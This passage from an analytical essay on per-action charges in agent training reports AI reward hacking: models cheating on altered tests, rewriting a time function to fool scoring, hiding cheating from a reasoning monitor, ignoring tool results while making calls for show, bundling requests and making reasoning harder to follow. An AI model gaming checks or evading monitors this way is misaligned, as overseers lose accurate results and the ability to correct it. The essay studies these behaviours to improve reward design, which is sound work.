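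CARE-PO also adds a successful attempt from the training data to each group of eight. Suppose all eight attempts fail without making a call. Each gets a reward of 0, so the model can't learn anything from comparing them. If the added success found all the evidence but used ten calls on a task with a budget of four, its reward with γ = 1 is about 0.55, which raises the group's average to 0.06. The attempts without calls are now below average, and training pushes the model towards the successful example. If all eight attempts had instead been correct without calls, each would have received 1, and the added example would be below average and go unused.

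The evidence for these remedies comes mainly from testing them together. CARE-PO differs from OTC-PO in its target, its treatment of failures and its added examples, so the 27B comparison can't show which of these prevented the collapse. The researchers separately removed only the charge for missing evidence, at 9B, where OTC-PO hadn't collapsed either. Without it, success stayed almost the same, at 39.6% compared with 39.8%, while calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per task. In that test, the charge reduced calls on failed attempts. It may still help prevent collapse in a larger model, but this result doesn't show that.

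The package also takes a lot of preparation. For every training task, the designer needs a successful attempt, a list of the evidence the task requires, and an answer that a program can grade.

### Charging less while the model is still failing

Another remedy is to introduce the price gradually. In the maze experiment, delaying the message penalty let agents learn their code but saved few messages. *Learning When Not to Act* achieves a similar delay without a schedule, by weakening the charge on questions that the model often gets wrong. It multiplies an attempt's reward by

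d + (1 − d)e^(−β(m − n))

where d is the share of attempts in the group that fail, n is the fewest calls in a correct attempt, and β (beta) sets the strength of the charge. Take β = 1 and a correct answer with two calls more than necessary. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, it keeps 78% of its reward. If 14 succeed, it keeps only 24%. For about the first 25 training steps, when the model was often wrong, changing β made little difference to performance.

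The method also forbids tools in at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question, which shows whether the model can answer without them. This addresses overuse, but it can't get a model that has stopped calling tools to start again, because it only adds more attempts without calls. CARE-PO's added successes address that problem.

Removing the per-call penalty from this method raised calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, from 1.99 to 3.49 per question. The answer score fell from 54.1 to 51.2, so the extra calls didn't help. Removing the initial training on worked examples barely changed the number of calls but lowered the score much further, to 32.7. Without that training, the model gained less from its searches, which supports the concern about penalizing calls to a tool before an agent can use it.

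The reward formula printed in the paper has a flaw. It multiplies the −1 for a badly formatted answer by the same factor, so extra calls reduce the penalty. With 14 of 16 attempts correct, a badly formatted answer with two extra calls scores −0.24 instead of −1. A multiplicative reward therefore needs to treat negative scores separately.

### Charging only correct answers

Fang and Sun's *AdaTIR* subtracts a penalty for calls only from correct answers, and only on questions the model gets right more than 20% of the time. When such an answer uses m calls out of a maximum M, the reward is 1 − λ sin(πm/2M). This is the same as multiplying success by an efficiency factor, because failures still score 0. Whether a reward penalizes failed attempts therefore matters more than whether it is additive or multiplicative.

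To prevent sign reversal, AdaTIR scores correctness and efficiency separately within each group, then limits the efficiency score to slightly less than the correctness score. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has a correctness score of 0.58. Even the largest efficiency penalty leaves it at 0.06, so training still encourages it. If all the attempts are correct, the correctness score is zero and the efficiency penalty can't exceed about 0.0001, so training gives the model almost no further incentive to drop calls.

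Fang and Sun tested this limit on a 1.5B model allowed at most one call per problem. Without the limit, calls on AIME 2025 fell from 0.97 to 0.27 per problem and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. Training broke down near step 1,100, when the model's updates suddenly became very large. With the limit, training remained stable, calls fell only to 0.70 and accuracy stayed at 26.7%. The difference in stability is better evidence for the limit than the difference in accuracy, which amounts to only two of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

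Models trained with AdaTIR still skip some useful calls. Fang and Sun classified the failures of their main models, excluding problems that both the new model and the comparison model got wrong. On AIME problems, the share of failures in which the model should have used code but relied on its own reasoning rose from 8.1% to 26.5%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, partly because output from faulty code misled the model less often.

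*Learning When Not to Act* had the opposite problem of too many calls. Its 7B model, built on the same base model as AdaTIR's, scored 92.0% on GSM8K but made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with AdaTIR's 0.02. The smaller penalty for calls on hard questions can't explain this, because if 90% of a group's attempts are correct and one of them made no calls, a single unnecessary call removes more than half of a correct answer's reward. The two methods used different training data and tools, which may account for part of the difference. The model may also have learned to do without tools mainly when told to, because the attempts without tools came with a prompt forbidding them.

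## Ways to avoid the charge or earn from it

Even if the charge is set at the right level and the agent is fully trained, the charge applies only to what the reward function counts, so the agent may still be able to avoid it or even earn from it.

### Packing several requests into one

Bundling means putting several requests into one charged action. Suppose each message places a burden of 0.1 on the helper for the interruption, plus 0.1 for each question to be answered. A charge of 0.2 per message is then right for messages with one question. If the agent puts five questions in one message, the charge is still 0.2, but the burden is 0.6. If the answers together add 0.4 to the chance of success, the message raises the recorded reward by 0.2 and lowers the true value by 0.2.

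The usual way to stop a model from bundling several questions into one message is to count questions instead of messages, as Rajput and Vogelstein did in their study of clarifying questions. Their simulated user counted "What is X and what is Y?" as two questions. They anticipated bundling as a way to avoid a per-message charge, but because they counted questions from the start, their experiment can't show how often a model would do this. Bundling clearly takes no special skill, since a trained model put two numbered questions in a single message in one of the dialogues they print, even though this didn't lower its question count.

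A model penalized per question can still ask broad ones. The study counts a request to describe the full behaviour of one concept as a single question. In another dialogue, the problem description broke off before explaining the task, and the trained model asked what the task was and what to do with the list of numbers. This counted as one question, and the reply gave the whole rule. The question was sensible, but a person might need much longer to answer it than to confirm a detail.

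A charge per question also removes a good reason to bundle questions. In the example, five questions burden the helper by 0.6 in one message and by 1.0 in five messages, but a charge of 0.2 per question totals 1.0 either way. Charging 0.1 per message plus 0.1 per question would match the burden exactly. The designer would have to know both numbers, and the extra burden of long answers would still go uncharged unless someone measured the helper's time.

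### Uncharged substitutes

An agent can also replace the charged action with something the reward function doesn't count. Let s be the chance that the substitute produces a recorded success. The agent then asks for help only when

(q − s)v > c

On a hard job in the running example, where help always works, the break-even price for help is 0.8. If the agent can fake a result that the checker accepts 70% of the time, the break-even price drops to 0.3, so at a price of 0.4 the agent fakes the result instead of asking. If the fake passes 90% of the time, the agent prefers it even at the right price of 0.2. The recorded reward is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, but the designer gets a worthless result.

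Many substitutes for a penalized action are harmless, such as guessing on an easy job or reasoning a little longer instead of asking a question. A substitute does damage when the checker can't distinguish its results from real successes, or when it uses up something the reward doesn't count.

Fang and Sun observed one substitute for a charged action among the failures they classified: the model reasoned in text when it should have run code. Their penalty counted the calls but not the extra text. Switching to another tool is also easy to anticipate. If a designer charges for searches but not for downloading pages, the agent might guess web addresses and download pages until it finds the fact it needs. The designer can charge for both at their actual cost, but only after thinking of the substitute.

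### A free option to stop and flag

Cheating on the task is a more serious substitute, and several experiments have tested whether models cheat less when they can easily call in a person. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. Correct code fails the altered tests, so a model whose code passes them all must have cheated. On one set of software repair tasks with altered tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, even though its prompt discouraged cheating.

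The researchers then let the models submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the unaltered tasks fell only slightly, so the models weren't giving up on everything.

This is good evidence that some models will flag a problem instead of cheating if they have an easy way to do so. It doesn't show how large a penalty for flagging would make them cheat again, because flagging carried no penalty and the researchers didn't train the models on any reward. The option to flag also let models stop early. Without it, they had to keep going for a fixed number of turns while learning which tests they had failed. Allowing several submissions had raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%,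 so part of the benefit may have come from letting models stop early. Flagging also differs from asking for help because it ends the run without an answer.

The wording of instructions can matter as much as the option itself. On a set of simpler tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) compares conditions with and without a reporting tool and a written policy against reward hacking, to separate their effects. But the prompt for the combined condition also orders the agent to escalate instead of proceeding, while another condition's prompt only forbids it to complete the task. Some of the combined effect may therefore come from the changed instruction.

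Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave similar tasks to agents working alone and in teams. The agents could report a faulty test without penalty. Working alone, 7% of agents based on one OpenAI model cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

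Letting agents report problems without a penalty is therefore not enough to prevent cheating in every model. The added sentence made cheating look more likely to succeed, and many agents responded by cheating. A penalty for reporting should also encourage cheating, because it would make the honest choice less attractive, but none of these experiments varies that penalty.

A calculation shows what such an experiment could test. Suppose an accepted program earns 1, a detected cheat loses 1, an honest program that fails earns 0, and a report loses c. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors detected between 42% and 65% of the cheating on software repairs. At 65% detection, cheating earns 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 on average, so reporting is better if c is below 0.30. At 42%, cheating earns 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 on average, which is better than reporting even if c is 0.

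If reporting a wrong test carries any charge, though, the agent does better by submitting honest code that it knows will fail, because that earns 0 and reporting earns less. The designer would then see a failed job and never learn that the test was wrong. A designer can avoid this by waiving the charge on reports and rewarding correct ones. Someone then has to check the reports, because otherwise the agent can collect the reward by flagging everything.

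Detection rates may also fall once detection affects training. Vaid recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward and optimised strongly, the agents kept cheating but hid it in their written reasoning.

A charge on messages could also suppress useful warnings. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Like the lookout robot in the earlier example, the sender would have no reason to accept even a small charge unless its reward included the benefit to the team.

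### Charges on written reasoning

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A charge per token is a per-action penalty where each action is writing one token. At 0.0001 per token, the charge for 1,000 tokens of reasoning is 0.1. If that much reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 on easy jobs and from 0.2 to 0.6 on hard ones, the correct response to the charge is to reason only on the hard jobs.

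If only reasoning tokens are charged, the model can do its working in the final answer, or make more tool calls if those are free. It can also fit the same reasoning into fewer tokens by using private abbreviations or leaving out steps. None of this has to lower accuracy, but it matters to anyone who checks the reasoning for mistakes or cheating. Unless the reward accounts for readability, the charge gives the model a reason to make its reasoning harder to follow.

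*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that could detect this, each scored from 0 to 4 on problems the model solved correctly. Legibility is whether a person who shares the user's languages can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text includes every step needed to reach the answer, leaving no difficult ones for a reader with the user's expertise to fill in. Private abbreviations would lower legibility. Reasoning in a language the user can't read could have no legibility but still have full coverage.

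The case that length penalties make reasoning less readable rests mainly on the incentive. Baker and colleagues penalized what the reasoning revealed, not its length. A direct test would train the same model with and without a per-token penalty and compare both measures at equal accuracy. Until then, less readable reasoning is a plausible but unproven risk of length penalties.

A designer could penalize only the tokens beyond a reasonable number, which would remove the pressure to shorten explanations that are already brief. The designer could also reward legibility and coverage directly. But coverage measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the text, so a model could earn that reward with a complete, tidy explanation that had little to do with how it found the answer.

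### Bonuses larger than the charge

Designers sometimes add a bonus for useful calls so that the per-action penalty doesn't discourage tool use. Srinivasan tested such a bonus in the small tool-use environment described earlier. The agent gained 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool, lost 0.05 for each call to an unsuitable one, and lost 0.01 at every step. A second call to the right tool provided no new information but earned the bonus again, for a net gain of 0.09.

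Running out of the ten allowed steps counted as a wrong answer, so the best policy was to call the tool nine times and then answer. The trained agents came close, averaging 8.1 calls. The table compares them with agents trained on two other rewards. Its last column shows what each group would have earned under the reward with the bonus, ignoring discounting.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calls per task | Accuracy minus 0.1 per call | Reward including the bonus |
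|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness and step cost | 0.997 | 1.32 | 0.865 | 1.11 |
| The same, with 0.05 charged per call | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.885 | 1.07 |
| Correctness, step cost and call bonus | 0.980 | 8.09 | 0.171 | 1.70 |

The agents trained with the bonus still solved nearly all the tasks, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice a difference. But they made about six times as many calls as the agents rewarded mainly for correctness.

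A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly has the same effect as reducing the penalty for the action that earns it. Here the step penalty was 0.01 and the bonus was 0.1, so each useful call earned a net reward of 0.09. An additional penalty of 0.15 per call would have turned this into a net penalty of 0.06, but the designer could have achieved the same result without the bonus by setting the penalty for useful calls to 0.06.

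Giving the bonus only for the first call to each tool would stop the repetition, but it could still encourage calls that aren't worthwhile. On an easy task that needs one tool, the call is worth only 0.09, so the agent shouldn't make it if the charge is 0.15 per call. A one-time bonus of 0.1 raises the call's value to 0.19 before the charge, so the agent makes it anyway.

### Potential-based shaping

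In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress on the task. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a whole episode the changes add up to the final potential minus the starting one, because everything in between cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, all policies that start in the same state receive the same total, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. An agent that goes round a loop and returns to the same state gains nothing. With discounting, the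 terms cancel in the same way once each is weighted by how late it comes.

In Srinivasan's environment, the potential could be 0.1 for each necessary result the agent has obtained. The first useful call would then earn 0.1, a repeated call would earn nothing, and answering would lose the 0.1 because the potential returns to zero. With a penalty of 0.15 per call, making the call on an easy task would again be a mistake. Even a potential that rose by 0.1 with every call would add no net reward, since nine calls would earn 0.9 and answering would lose it. The designer must also reset the potential when time runs out, or the agent could keep the bonus by never answering.

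Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward based on states and actions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task. A plain per-action cost has no such guarantee. An agent that asks two questions and ends up back in its starting state permanently loses 2c. This is intentional, because the designer adds the charge to change the best policy.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, so it can't replace a charge or correct a wrong one. It can help during training, when an agent that can't yet use a tool well may stop calling it. Shaping gives the agent some reward as soon as it obtains a useful result. The designer still has to know which results are useful, and the guarantee applies only to the best policy, which training may not find.

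### Calls made for show

A call is also useless if the agent ignores the result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The agent earns a high reward by making properly formatted calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

Ma and colleagues studied research agents trained on formatting and correct answers. In one test, they replaced the tool's results with the word "content". The baseline agent often wrote that it had found the information and carried on. They print one example and describe the pattern as consistent, but they don't give a rate. They also found that a version of the agent with more tools made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. This is weaker evidence, because search results alone may be enough for many questions.

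A charge discourages calls that add nothing, since each one lowers the recorded reward. But if a rule or another part of the reward requires the agent to consult a source, making one call and ignoring the result may satisfy the requirement at the lowest charge.

Ma and colleagues try to reward using evidence instead of merely requesting it. Their reward averages three parts:

1. After each call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and cite the items it used. A valid statement earns 1 and an invalid one loses 1, averaged over the steps.
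2. During training, the method replaces evidence that the agent called helpful with unrelated text, and rewards the agent if its confidence in the evidence falls. If the agent called a result unhelpful, the method inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in confidence.
3. The final answer earns up to 1, at first mainly for agreeing with the cited evidence and later mainly for being correct.

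When the results were blank, the agent trained this way noted that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool. On all seven sets of general questions, its answers also matched the reference answers better than the baseline's did, though both had the same tools.

The method still rewards unnecessary calls. An agent that answers from memory gets nothing for the first part of the reward, so late in training a correct answer without a call earns about 1/3. If the agent first runs one pointless search and correctly labels the result unhelpful, it earns 1 for the first part, and its total is at least 2/3 if the second part isn't negative. A charge would have to exceed 1/3 per call to cancel this advantage. The first part is an average, so extra calls don't increase the advantage, and the agent has no reason to repeat calls as Srinivasan's agent did.

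### Paying for what an answer reveals

CIGAsk, a method that Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed for ambiguous questions, rewards the agent for the information it obtains. Suppose a user asks about a figure in a financial table but doesn't specify the year. The agent can ask which year, and a simulated user replies. A frozen copy of the language model then estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply. The reward for the question is

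0.3 × (log P(with reply) − log P(without reply))

If the reply raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. Asking the same question again should earn almost nothing, because the first reply already provided the information.

The method keeps the scoring model frozen so that training can't change the score. When Li and colleagues had the model in training score its own questions, the quality of its final answers, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale of 0 to 1.

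A second reward applies once per dialogue. If the user's query is ambiguous, the agent gains 0.3 for asking at least one question and loses 0.3 for asking none. If the query is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 otherwise. The next table shows what happened to a 7-billion-parameter model when the researchers removed each reward.

| Rewards added to answer quality | Answer quality | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries |
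|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information reward only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Once-per-dialogue reward only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The once-per-dialogue reward did the most to make the model ask, while the information reward improved its answers after it asked. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

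With the full method, the agent also asks many needless questions. Only 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, and the agent asks on 26% of the clear ones, so about 60% of the dialogues with a question didn't need one. The second reward partly explains this. If the agent thinks a query is ambiguous with probability a, asking earns an average of 0.6a − 0.3, and not asking earns −0.3a. Asking is therefore better whenever a is above 1/3, even if the query is probably clear. The information reward adds a further incentive, and without it the rate of asking on clear queries fell to 16.7%.

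The model sometimes wrote a question and answered it itself, or wrote one that just restated the query. These failures were about twice as common among its questions when the researchers removed the once-per-dialogue reward.

The limits on the information reward may leave a loophole. The method caps a gain in log-probability at 2 and a loss at 0.5, then multiplies by 0.3. If a confusing reply lowered the log-probability by 2 and a second reply restored it, the agent would lose 0.15 and then gain 0.6, although it had learned nothing overall. Li and colleagues don't report this happening, and it is unlikely with a truthful simulated user.

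The frozen copy can also become a poor guide to what the agent needs, because as the agent improves, it may earn a reward for asking a question whose answer only the copy still needs. The scores require the correct answer and a label for each query's ambiguity, which designers rarely have outside training data. Neither reward accounts for the user's time, so a question that takes an hour to answer earns as much as one that takes a second.

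### Costs built into the environment

Perhaps better counting can never solve the problem, because whatever the designer penalises, some other action carries no penalty. ImpossibleBench partly supports this view. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. But read-only files didn't stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected output, or that changed how the program compared two values. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four cheating methods in more than 14% of the cheats the researchers classified.

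The argument goes too far if it is meant to cover every task. Srinivasan's agents had only four actions, so he could list every alternative to a tool call. The only real substitute was to answer without the tool, which is what a charge should encourage on easy tasks. Nobody can list every alternative for a coding agent that can edit files and run any program it writes.

One response is to build the cost into the environment instead of the reward function. In one of the maze experiments, a request uses up a turn, and the agent can't avoid losing that turn by fooling a counter. Srinivasan also tested a hard limit, beyond which calls did nothing. With limits of two or three calls, the agents stayed about 98.5% accurate and made about one call per task. With a limit of one, accuracy fell to 87.3% because some tasks needed two tools. A limit of one would also have stopped an agent from earning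 the useful-call bonus more than once.

Built-in costs are harder to escape, but if each request uses a turn, the agent has even more reason to put five questions into one. It can also still cheat or guess without making a request.

The agent must also be unable to change the penalty. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models such as o3 had cheated in its tests, in one case by replacing the function that reads the time to trick the scoring program. If the agent can edit the software that measures its delays, a time penalty is no harder to escape than one based on counting actions. Limits are safer when a system outside the agent's control enforces them, for example by delivering questions to the helper and refusing any beyond the limit.

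A designer can look for substitutes that nobody thought of by checking jobs that used to need help. In the running example, an agent working alone succeeds on only 20% of hard jobs. If it stops asking for help on them and its recorded success rate is still 90%, it has either become much better at the work or found a substitute. Someone has to inspect a sample of those jobs to find out which.
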